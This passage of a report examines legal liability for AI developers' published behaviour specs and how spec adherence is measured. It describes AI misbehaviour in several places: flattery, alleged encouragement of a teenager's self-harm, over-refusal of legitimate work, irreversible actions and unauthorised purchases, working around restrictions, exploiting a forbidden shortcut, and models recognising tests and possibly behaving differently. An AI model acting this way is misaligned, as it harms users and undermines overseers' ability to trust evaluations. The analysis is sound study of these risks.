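| Flattery | No | Only if it amounts to a systemic risk such as harmful manipulation |
| Political balance | No | Probably not |
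| Conduct toward minors | No | Only if the developer identifies a related systemic risk |

The answers in the middle column follow from the definition of catastrophic risk. The harm has to come from a single incident, and the model has to have done one of the listed things. A model that gives bad advice in a million separate conversations could do enormous damage without meeting either condition. If SB 53 had been in force in April 2025, it would not have covered an announcement by OpenAI that GPT-4o never flattered its users, even though the announcement would have been false. The act also would not cover a false promise on the product page that an assistant will ask before it deletes a file, unless losing the files could cause catastrophic damage.

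The two state acts can cover claims about whether a model deceives its developer to escape control, but they usually don't cover claims about whether it tells customers the truth. Other laws fill small parts of this gap. A Utah law requires suppliers of mental health chatbots to disclose that users are talking to an AI, and a federal executive order requires the language models that the government buys to be truthful and open about ideological judgments. Chan notes that federal agencies can ask the vendors of these models what they did to make the models' answers factual. Neither state act gives parents a similar right to ask how a chatbot talks to a 13-year-old.

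## Consumer protection, contracts and injury suits

Consumer protection law covers much of what the state AI acts leave out, including flattery, everyday honesty and the treatment of children. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Customers can also write a developer's claims into their contracts, and families who blame a chatbot for a death have begun to use model specs as evidence.

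### Deception without intent or loss

Since 1983, the FTC has defined deception as a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. If a company aims a claim at teenagers, the FTC considers how a reasonable teenager would take it. The agency ignores puffery, as courts do in securities cases, and presumes that explicit claims about a product are material.

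It also judges the overall impression, so a caveat in one document may not offset a bold claim in another. OpenAI admits in its Model Spec that its models fall short of it, but that would probably do little to defend an advertisement that called ChatGPT safe for teenagers, because few parents would see both.

| | Securities fraud (Rule 10b-5) | Deception (Section 5) |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Intent or recklessness | None required |
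| Transaction | Purchase or sale of a security | No sale required |
| Loss | Investors must prove it; the SEC need not | None required |
| Evidence before speaking | No separate requirement | Required for objective claims |
| Who can sue | SEC and investors | FTC only, though states enforce similar laws |

If OpenAI had advertised GPT-4o in late April 2025 as a source of frank feedback, and its staff had sincerely believed this, investors could hardly have proved scienter (intent to deceive, or recklessness). The FTC could still have brought a case because the model was flattering users.

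### Evidence before the claim

An objective claim can be deceptive even if it turns out to be true. In a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy, the FTC established that advertisers need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. How much evidence they need depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, and what experts in the field consider adequate, and a company that writes "tests show" must have the tests.

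A developer that advertises "our assistant asks before it deletes a file" without checking that this is true has a legal problem even if the assistant always asks. After an update, tests of the old version may no longer support the claim. The company repeats the claim to every new visitor to the page, so it probably can't rely on evidence that was good only when it wrote the claim. This is stricter than securities law, where courts still disagree about whether companies have any duty to update.

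The FTC applied the rule to an AI accuracy claim in its 2025 case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that independent tests on general writing found the tool to be 53 percent accurate, and that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing. A developer would run a similar risk if it tested a chatbot on short conversations and advertised the score as if it also applied to long ones.

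Workado settled with the FTC through a consent order, which binds the company without a trial. The company may not make claims about how well its products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, email customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance annually for four years. The order did not include a fine. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but each later violation of an order can cost the company more than $50,000.

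### Privacy policies as a precedent

The FTC has enforced privacy policies as promises since the late 1990s. For most of that time no general federal law required companies to publish one, but a company that published one had to follow it. The agency enforces these policies even though almost nobody reads them, so a developer would gain little by arguing that few consumers read its spec.

The case against the messaging app Snapchat was partly about how the product behaved. The company told users that their photos would disappear forever, although recipients had several easy ways to save them. It settled in 2014 and accepted 20 years of outside privacy assessments. Facebook settled privacy charges in 2012, then paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 over the government's allegation that it had violated the settlement order.

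The FTC has also objected to a company changing a promise retroactively. Gateway Learning, which sold the reading program Hooked on Phonics, said it would not share customers' data without their consent, then rented the data to marketers. It later revised its policy and applied the new terms to data it already held. In 2004 the FTC challenged both practices. By analogy, a developer that uses a rule in its spec to sell a year's subscription might still be bound by that rule if it edits the spec in the third month.

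The analogy is weaker where a model's behavior varies. A company decides whether to sell its customers' data, so a single sale breaks a promise not to sell it. A language model may follow a rule in a million conversations and break it in the next. The FTC would have to decide what failure rate a reasonable consumer expects, and that rate probably differs between a rule about bullet points and a rule about suicide.

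### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency has been investigating potential consumer protection violations since the summer and declined to comment further.

*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed person who said each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The marketing material matters most for a deception case, because the FTC has to identify what the companies led consumers to believe.

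On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson confirmed the demand in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) and said that people at other AI companies had also received demands, without naming them. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

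The FTC has not publicly identified the statements it is examining, and it is unclear whether it asked for specs or system cards. Its demand for documents is not an accusation, and by early December it did not appear to have filed a complaint against or settled with either company. If it does act, it may not need to prove that a company made a false statement. Section 5 also lets it challenge a practice as "unfair" if the practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. That test might fit incidents in which models broke into other organizations' systems, since the victims may never have read the developer's marketing.

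### State suits over safety claims

States enforce their own consumer protection statutes, many modeled on Section 5, and have moved faster than the FTC. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts the chatbot's errors with OpenAI's assurances to parents and with advertisements showing ChatGPT running farms and repairing cars. The state objects that the advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. It also quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which OpenAI could plausibly defend as puffery.

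Some of Florida's evidence against OpenAI is imprecise. It cites a study that found errors in around 45% of chatbots' answers about world events, but that figure covers several companies' chatbots. Florida mentions OpenAI's "Model Specifications" when arguing that its courts have jurisdiction over the nonprofit that publishes them, but the assurances it quotes come mainly from marketing.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They also say OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research contributed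 to a false appearance of safety. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause in testing advanced models, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026).

According to Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT, that users under 18 need a parent's permission, and that its safeguards for teenagers are "designed to reduce" exposure to harmful content. "Designed to reduce" is easier to substantiate than a flat claim of safety. Nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims, and they may well disagree with one another.

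### When a claim becomes a contract term

A business customer may have a more direct remedy if its contract covers the behavior. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law that nearly every state has adopted, a seller's factual statement or promise about goods becomes an express warranty if it is part of the "basis of the bargain". The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. Courts disagree about whether online software counts as goods, but a specific promise in a signed contract binds the seller under ordinary contract law either way.

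Developers write their terms to keep other statements out of the contract. OpenAI's consumer terms in early 2025 offered ChatGPT "as is", disclaimed any warranty of accuracy, and limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Business contracts often add a clause making the signed document the entire agreement, which can prevent a spec on a public website from becoming part of it. A contractual disclaimer doesn't stop the FTC or a state from suing over a deceptive advertisement.

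Enterprise software contracts often include a warranty that the service will work substantially as its documentation describes, so a large customer could try to negotiate a definition of "documentation" that includes the spec. But a warranty that the model "should" be honest would be hard to enforce. A careful buyer would attach a dated copy of the spec, pick the few behaviors that matter to its business, and agree on a test and a maximum failure rate for each. It would also require notice before the developer changes the model during the contract, because earlier test results might not apply to the changed model.

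Even then, the remedy may be only a repair or a refund. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, contends that developers routinely use business contracts to shift liability to customers who have little ability to test the models. The bill would void clauses that make those customers cover a developer's liability, and it would also void users' waivers of their own claims. It gives no figures on how common such clauses are.

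### Selling models to the federal government

A July 2025 executive order requires the government's language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. A vendor can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing ideological judgments built into the model, and the order lists system prompts, specifications and evaluations among the documents it can use to do so. A published spec can therefore become part of a vendor's evidence that it is complying with a contract.

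The order also directs agencies to put both principles into their contracts. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor didn't fix a violation, the vendor must pay to remove the model. Chan points out that these rules don't cover other behaviors, so an agency that cares how a model treats minors or handles files has to negotiate its own terms. Chan also expects that developers could give a government client fuller documents than they publish, and the client would then have more statements to hold the developers to.

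A false assurance to a federal buyer can create liability under the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that knowingly submit false claims for government money. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. The falsehood must also be material to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this standard demanding and said that if the government keeps paying despite knowing of a violation, that is strong evidence the violation wasn't material. A company that loses pays three times the government's damages plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the proceeds.

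Suppose a vendor tells an agency that its model gave neutral answers in 95 percent of internal tests, but its managers know that the version on offer scored 70 percent. If the claimed score helped win the contract, every later invoice could count as a false claim. If the 95 percent score was accurate at the time and an update later reduced it to 70 percent, the original assurance was true. But the vendor would run a serious risk of liability if it saw the new results and kept sending invoices or reports that repeated the old figure. A vague commitment to neutrality, or an honest mistake made with reasonable care, wouldn't be enough for liability.

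The nearest precedents concern cybersecurity. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes genetic sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold government agencies machines with security flaws while claiming that their software met recognized standards. The government argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had exploited the flaws, but no court ruled on that argument. An AI case over neutrality would be harder to prove because people disagree about what a neutral answer is. A case over a false test score would not have that problem.

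### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the changes to the Model Spec

Under product liability law, a developer can be liable for an injury if its product had a defective design, or if it failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. The person suing doesn't have to show that the developer said anything false. A spec is useful evidence in these suits because it records the behavior the developer chose.

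Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT running GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. In October they added detailed allegations about the Model Spec, which Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). The following table is based on the *First Amended Complaint* filed by their lawyers, Edelson PC.

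| Document | Instructions on self-harm | The parents' argument |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, July 2022 | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | A clear rule stopped dangerous conversations |
| Model Spec, May 8, 2024 | Let users feel heard, offer crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI gave up refusals five days before launching GPT-4o, to keep users engaged |
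| Model Spec, February 12, 2025 | Leaves self-harm off the list of disallowed content; "try to prevent imminent real-world harm" | OpenAI weakened the protection again two months before Adam died |

The parents use the earlier rule as proof that a safer design was feasible. They add that OpenAI still had its models refuse some requests for copyrighted material outright, so it knew how to stop a conversation. They also allege that the Spec's instructions were impossible, because it required the model to refuse requests about self-harm but also to assume good intentions and not ask users to clarify theirs. On this theory, the model was defective because it behaved as the Spec directed.

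The parents can also argue that ChatGPT broke the Spec. TIME noted that the February 2025 version still included the rule that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and they allege that ChatGPT did both. Juries can generally consider a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, though breaking such a rule isn't automatically negligence.

Test results support the allegation that OpenAI had not checked the behavior adequately. In the GPT-5 system card, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on single prompts asking for self-harm instructions but 73.5 percent in conversations with several turns. The parents infer that OpenAI had originally tested the model almost entirely with single prompts. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

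The parents' argument about the changing text has some weaknesses. They describe the 2022 guidelines as requiring refusal of any discussion of suicide, but the passage they reproduce covers only content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. They also date the end of the refusal rule to May 2024 in one place and February 2025 in another. Most importantly, they describe the Spec as though editing it reprogrammed ChatGPT. It doesn't, so they will need training records or other internal evidence to connect each revision to the version of ChatGPT Adam used. They allege that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, but the timing alone doesn't show that the February revision caused the increase.

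It is also unclear whether refusing would have been safer. "I can't answer that" could leave a suicidal person more alone, which may be why OpenAI told the model to stay in the conversation and offer crisis resources. But in September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT immediately tell such users that it isn't human and refer them to people who can help. A jury could reasonably find that OpenAI should have chosen something between refusing and continuing indefinitely.

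### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025). It also said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and it relied on the limit on liability in its terms (Stocktwits, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*). OpenAI added that its usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, a defense that PC Gamer found hard to believe.

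OpenAI's argument from its terms looks weaker than its argument about causation. In California, minors can generally cancel their contracts, and a deceased minor's heirs can do the same. OpenAI will also have difficulty calling these conversations unforeseeable misuse, because its own Spec included instructions for handling them. The 100 referrals are better evidence for the company, but the parents' complaint is about ChatGPT's other responses.

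The case has not reached trial. On February 3, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy grouped it with 11 other suits over ChatGPT and paused them all until a judge could take over the group. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October, lawyers filed four more suits, which they expect to join the group. No judge appears to have ruled on whether the changes to the Spec made ChatGPT defective.

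OpenAI may still argue that ChatGPT isn't a "product" in the legal sense. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says courts increasingly ask whether a software feature works like something product law already covers, such as a safety mechanism. The guide adds that even a company that wins on such a point can first have to hand over records of its design decisions and internal tests. For a spec, those records could include earlier drafts, the reasons for each edit, and the test results staff had seen when they approved it.

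## Measuring whether a model follows its specification

Investors, regulators and juries may want to know how often a model does what its developer's spec says. Researchers usually report the percentage of test conversations in which the model complied. That figure depends on the model, but also on which conversations the testers chose, who graded the responses and how bad a response had to be to fail.

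### From a document to a score

Most testers follow steps similar to those Guo and Wolfe describe in their account of OpenAI's Model Spec Evals. Testers first split the spec into clauses that a short conversation can test. Guo and Wolfe took 225 of these from the Model Spec, including the rule that the assistant must follow all applicable instructions except those that conflict with an instruction of higher authority. Other researchers have split versions of the same document into 46 and 197 parts, so there is no agreed list of what a model has to get right.

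The next step is to write prompts that give the model a chance to break each clause. Guo and Wolfe wrote 596, with help from models such as GPT-5. In one, a developer has set up a "HaikuBot" that may only answer with a single haiku, and a user asks for three romantic ones to choose from. The model fails if it writes all three. At least one researcher read every prompt to check that it was realistic and tested the intended clause.

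The testers then grade the model's responses, usually with another language model because there are too many for people to read. OpenAI uses GPT-5 Thinking, which receives the Spec, the conversation and a short rubric. Under the haiku rubric, anything other than a single haiku fails. The grader scores each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and OpenAI uses the median. A 6 or 7 counts as compliant and anything lower as a failure, so lowering the cutoff to 5 could raise every model's overall score.

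The grader needs testing too. Guo and Wolfe wrote sample responses, had people label them compliant or not, and checked whether the grader agreed. When it didn't, they looked for the mistake in the rubric, the grader's reasoning and the human label. They don't report how often the grader and the human labels disagreed. That figure would help readers judge how far to trust the scores.

Finally, the testers report the results, ideally clause by clause. The overall compliance rate is usually simply the share of conversations that comply, as in *ASSERT* (2026), a general procedure for auditing AI systems. *ASSERT* also has testers record the behavior, the setting and the models they used in a single file. Another team can then rerun one stage, such as the grading, and see whether the result changes.

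Short prompts can miss failures that appear only after a user has kept pressing the model. Many researchers therefore use Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes how it works. An auditor model receives a brief instruction about what to test, invents a scenario and talks to the target model over many turns. It can normally go back and try a different approach if the first one fails. A judge then reads the transcript.

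### OpenAI's scores and their margin of error

Guo and Wolfe published scores for six models. We calculated the margins in the last column from the scores and the number of prompts.

| Model | Compliant responses | Sampling error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | ±3.6 points |
| o3 | 80% | ±3.2 points |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% | ±3.1 points |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% | ±2.5 points |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% | ±2.9 points |
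| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% | ±2.7 points |

The margin comes from the standard formula for a proportion, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of prompts. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, p is 0.87 and n is 596, so the margin is about 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. If the testers had drawn a different set of 596 prompts of the same kind, the score could easily have been 85% or 89%.

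GPT-5 Thinking scored 2 points higher than the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the margin of error for the difference between two such scores is about 3.7 points. The table therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.4 Thinking follows the Spec less well, or that GPT-5.3 Instant improved on GPT-5 Instant. The 17-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking is far too large to be due to chance.

That calculation treats the two sets of results as unrelated, although every model answered the same prompts. A paired comparison uses only the prompts on which two models received different verdicts. The 2-point gap amounts to about 12 prompts. If GPT-5 Thinking passed 20 prompts that GPT-5.4 Thinking failed, and the reverse happened on 8, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap. Chance could easily explain it if the numbers were 56 and 44. Anyone with the individual verdicts could run this comparison.

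The scores for single clauses are much less certain, because the 596 prompts are spread over 225 clauses, an average of fewer than three each. A model that passes three out of three could still fail such prompts more than half the time. Guo and Wolfe therefore call the results a "low-resolution view" and plan to add more prompts. They also left out images and tasks in which the model acts on its own, so the results don't show, for example, whether the assistant asks before it deletes a file. OpenAI measures images and such tasks with other tests.

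### Scores from other audits

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) tested 16 models from six developers. Its minimum standard was that a model should satisfy its developer's spec as judged by that developer's own model, since the developer could hardly object to that judge. The study could apply this standard to only three developers, because the other three had published nothing the researchers considered a behavior spec. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%.

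These scores are a poor ranking of the three companies, because the researchers tested each company's models against a different document. Anthropic's was its 2023 constitution, and Google's was the set of rules for Sparrow, although the models tested were Gemini models. The absolute scores also depend partly on the method. GPT-4.1 wrote many prompts for each of 118 statements, and the researchers kept 20 per statement, chosen to draw out a range of good and bad responses. Prompts chosen this way will produce failures from almost any model.

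*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* tests models under more pressure. It splits Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, then uses Petri to try to make seven models per document break these rules over several turns. A second search looks for simple failures that Petri missed. The paper then checks the flagged transcripts against the spec and compares its findings with the developer's system card.

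The researchers found that newer models violated their specs much less often. On Anthropic's constitution, the violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. On the Model Spec, it fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2, and the severity of the worst violation fell from 10 to 7 on a ten-point scale. In most of the remaining failures, models kept up a human persona when someone asked whether they were an AI, took irreversible actions, or made up precise figures. The researchers couldn't tell whether the improvement came from training on the specs, better training in general, or models noticing that they were being tested.

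GPT-4o was tested in both this audit and OpenAI's. It failed 28% of OpenAI's everyday prompts but violated the Spec in only 11.7% of this audit's cases, even though the auditor was trying to make it fail. The most likely reason is that the two define failure differently. OpenAI fails any response that scores below 6, while this audit counted only violations confirmed by a second check. A company could truthfully quote either figure, so a percentage is not very informative about a model's behavior unless the method is given too.

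### Adherence results in system cards

In 2026, Anthropic began reporting how well Claude follows its constitution. The April system card for Claude Mythos Preview presented the results as a way of keeping Anthropic's promise to be open about where Claude's behavior departs from the company's intentions. Anthropic picked 40 areas in which the constitution calls for different behavior from that of a generally well-behaved model. An investigator model then built scenarios that forced Claude to choose between the two, about 25 for each area and 1,000 in all. A version of Claude Opus 4.6 graded each transcript on 15 dimensions, from −3 for a clear violation to +3 for complete alignment.

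Mythos Preview beat all the earlier models in the comparison on 8 of the 15 dimensions and was statistically level with the best of them on the other 7. Its worst transcripts are more informative than these averages because they show two kinds of fault. More often, the model was too cautious, refusing to write marketing copy for a legitimate financial product and to discuss published research on viruses. Less often, it gave in too easily, for instance by wavering about whether its values were its own when the investigator kept pressing. A single adherence score would combine these faults, although a developer would need to correct them in opposite directions.

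Later cards are less specific about the constitution. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 scored "particularly high on adherence to Claude's constitution". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, included "misaligned with the constitution" among several dozen measures in a broad behavioral audit. The audit ran about 4,100 investigations per model. The judge scores every transcript on nearly every measure, relevant or not, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. Anthropic says this often makes absolute scores hard to interpret, and that they are useful mainly for comparing models.

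That is a sensible way for researchers to see whether a new model is better than the last one. It is less useful to a customer or a court, because a developer's best model so far can still break an important rule far too often.

### What an average leaves out

Guo and Wolfe warn that OpenAI's absolute scores "should not be taken too seriously", because OpenAI doesn't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such conversations occur. A model can lose as many marks for using too many bullet points as for mishandling a suicidal user.

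A test score that isn't weighted by how often each kind of prompt occurs in real use can make a model look worse or better than users find it. Suppose half the prompts in a test are easy and the model passes 99% of them, while the other half are hard and it passes 60%. Its score is 79.5%. If only 5% of real conversations are hard, it complies in about 97% of them overall. The developer could honestly publish either figure, and readers would get quite different ideas of the model depending on which one they saw.

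Developers often choose hard test cases on purpose, because a test that every model passes can't show improvement. For this reason, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeatedly warns that its error rates don't represent average use. A 20% error rate on such a test doesn't mean that ChatGPT gives unsafe answers to a fifth of users.

Testing a model alone can also give different results from testing the deployed system. OpenAI measured how often its models caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases, in simulated office work. It tested them with and without its confirmation policy, an instruction about when to ask the user first. GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes in 18.8% of tests without the policy and 8.0% with it. Users get the policy by default, so the lower figure is closer to what they experience. The policy made less difference for the newer GPT-6 Astra, reducing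 the rate from 3.4% to 3.0%.

Other parts of the system can make behavior worse. When a safety filter stops Claude Fable 5.1 from answering, an older model may take over the conversation. Anthropic repeated part of its audit with the filters and substitute model in place and found slightly worse results on several measures, because the substitute was less well aligned. A test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed this. Testers can also get the settings wrong. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after it first published the card, because it had misconfigured the test.

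### Clauses that no answer can satisfy

Some low scores result from flaws in the spec. Ahmed and colleagues found that most models did badly on the clause about preventing imminent harm in OpenAI's spec. The clause required the assistant to try to prevent harm, but also to give only generic advice and disclaim any expertise. In one test, the graders failed every model shown for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved someone's life. OpenAI could raise its score on that clause by training its models to be less helpful in an emergency, but rewriting the clause would be better.

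In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such problems on a much larger scale. They started with 3,307 values that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations, such as business effectiveness and social equity, and generated more than 300,000 queries that each set two values against each other. One query asks whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than rich urban ones. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 put more weight on profit.

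The researchers gave the queries to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored how strongly each response favored or opposed the values in question. In more than 70,000 cases, some models favored a value that others opposed. The researchers suspected that models disagree most where specs give unclear guidance, so they checked the responses of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five violated it 5 to 13 times as often in the high-disagreement cases as in the others.

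If five models give varied answers and none complies, the specification may not allow a compliant answer. Zhang and colleagues found many direct contradictions. For example, the Model Spec's instructions were to assume that users have good intentions but also to withhold information that could be dangerous. A model asked for risky information with a legitimate research use has to break one of these rules. Adam Raine's parents make nearly the same complaint about the Spec's instructions on self-harm.

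The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. Queries that divide the models may just be harder, and models could fail hard queries even under a perfectly clear spec. The researchers concede that differences in training may also explain some of the disagreement. The values used in the study came from Claude's conversations, and mostly Claude models scored the responses, which could have affected the cases that stood out.

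Contradictions in a specification make full adherence hard to define. If two rules conflict in 3% of test conversations, no model can score above 97%. The developer can remove the conflict by stating which rule takes priority. It can also raise the score by making the text vaguer, since a model rarely violates a rule that requires very little. A rising score is therefore good evidence of better behavior only if the testers used the same version of the specification throughout.

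### Graders that resemble the model

GPT-5 Thinking got the highest score in OpenAI's table and was also the grader. A grader may give higher scores to responses that resemble its own, but this could also be a coincidence, since GPT-5 Thinking was a strong model and its lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking was within the margin of error. Anthropic acknowledged the same risk when it used Opus 4.6 to grade Mythos Preview, though it had tested earlier Claude graders for favoritism and did not think favoritism had a large effect on the results.

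In *SpecEval*, Ahmed and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google grade the same responses. The average of the three scores was not very different from the score that each developer's own model gave, which is some evidence against gross favoritism. The check can't detect a mistake that all three graders make, as with the CPR instructions, and an outside auditor who used the same graders would repeat it.

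Grader models from different companies often disagree about individual responses. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether responses complied with the Model Spec. Their agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a model pushed back when a user asked it to transform some text. Gemini passed the response because the Spec says the assistant should act like a conscientious employee, who may object to a bad request. Claude failed it because the Spec allows users to have their own material transformed. Both readings are reasonable, so a panel of people might well have split too.

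Grading errors can distort a score even if they don't favor any particular model. Suppose a model complies 99% of the time, and the grader wrongly fails 5% of compliant responses and wrongly passes 20% of violations. The published score will be about 94%, and even a perfectly compliant model would score only about 95%. The usual margin of error doesn't account for these errors, and running more prompts doesn't reduce the distortion. The remedy is to have people check a sample of the verdicts, including passes, and to publish how often the grader was wrong.

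### Models that recognize a test

A test score also reflects deployed behavior only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does with real users. Models are increasingly able to tell tests from real use. Anthropic reports that when outside testers asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to distinguish records of real use from imitations made for testing, it was right 78% of the time. In 12% of one set of evaluations, the model mentioned that it might be in a test without the testers raising the subject. It may have noticed in others without mentioning it.

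A good test result is weaker evidence if the model recognized the test, although recognizing a test doesn't prove that a model behaves better in it. The same testers never saw Mythos Preview start to sabotage AI safety research, but Anthropic advised readers to interpret that result cautiously because the model might act differently given a real opportunity.

The problem has probably grown since. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) examined the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for signs that it was treating a scenario as a test. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for these signs on 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. By Anthropic's definition, a score that high means the awareness was connected to a concrete choice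 by the model. cheema objects that the card contains almost nothing about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, so readers can't adjust the other results to account for them.

Under the constitution, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. An ordinary adherence test can't measure whether Claude follows this rule, because every conversation in it is a test. Researchers would have to run the same scenarios with and without obvious signs that they are artificial, or compare test results with a sample of real conversations.

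Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated how the model would have handled more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and found about half as many signs of serious misbehavior as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks from real work should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. But OpenAI's staff don't use the model as the public does, and OpenAI regards the result mainly as evidence about internal use.

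### What a clean result proves

In one of OpenAI's tests, researchers planted a forbidden shortcut in extremely difficult hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut 55.4% of the time and Astra never did, which is a clear improvement. The more times OpenAI ran the test, the more confident we can be that Astra's true rate is close to zero. The same applies to any rule that a model has not yet broken.

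Suppose testers run 3,000 independent conversations and find no violations. If the true violation rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The testers can therefore rule out rates above 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not rates below it. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the highest rate the testers can't rule out is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

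A popular assistant may have 100 million conversations of the same kind. At a rate of 0.1%, it could break the rule 100,000 times and still be consistent with the test result.

| Tests without a violation | Highest rate still plausible | Possible violations in 100 million similar conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 100 |

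The true number may be far smaller, even zero. The figures also depend on the tests being independent, which they often aren't. In Anthropic's constitution tests, about 25 conversations started from each set of instructions. Anthropic found that these conversations soon diverged, but if results from the same instructions had a correlation of even 0.1, the 1,000 transcripts would provide only as much information as about 300 independent ones. Three thousand rewordings of one scenario would mostly show how the model handles that scenario.

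Grading errors matter more when violations are rare. If a model violates its specification in 0.1% of 3,000 tests, and the grader wrongly fails 1% of good responses, the grader would flag about 30 good responses along with the three real violations. People would have to read all 33 to tell them apart. A grader that misses real violations is worse, because nobody has a reason to check a clean result.

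Anthropic accepts that some behaviors are too rare for any feasible number of audits to measure well. Monitoring actual use can cover far more conversations. When Anthropic monitored its internal traffic, it found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked. At that rate, 100 million responses could still include almost 10,000 cases. Most of the responses checked probably involved no restriction to work around, so the rate among those that did is probably higher.

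### Evidence for "usually" and "never"

A developer needs evidence to claim that its assistant usually or always asks before deleting a file, but not to write that "the assistant should never delete a file without asking".

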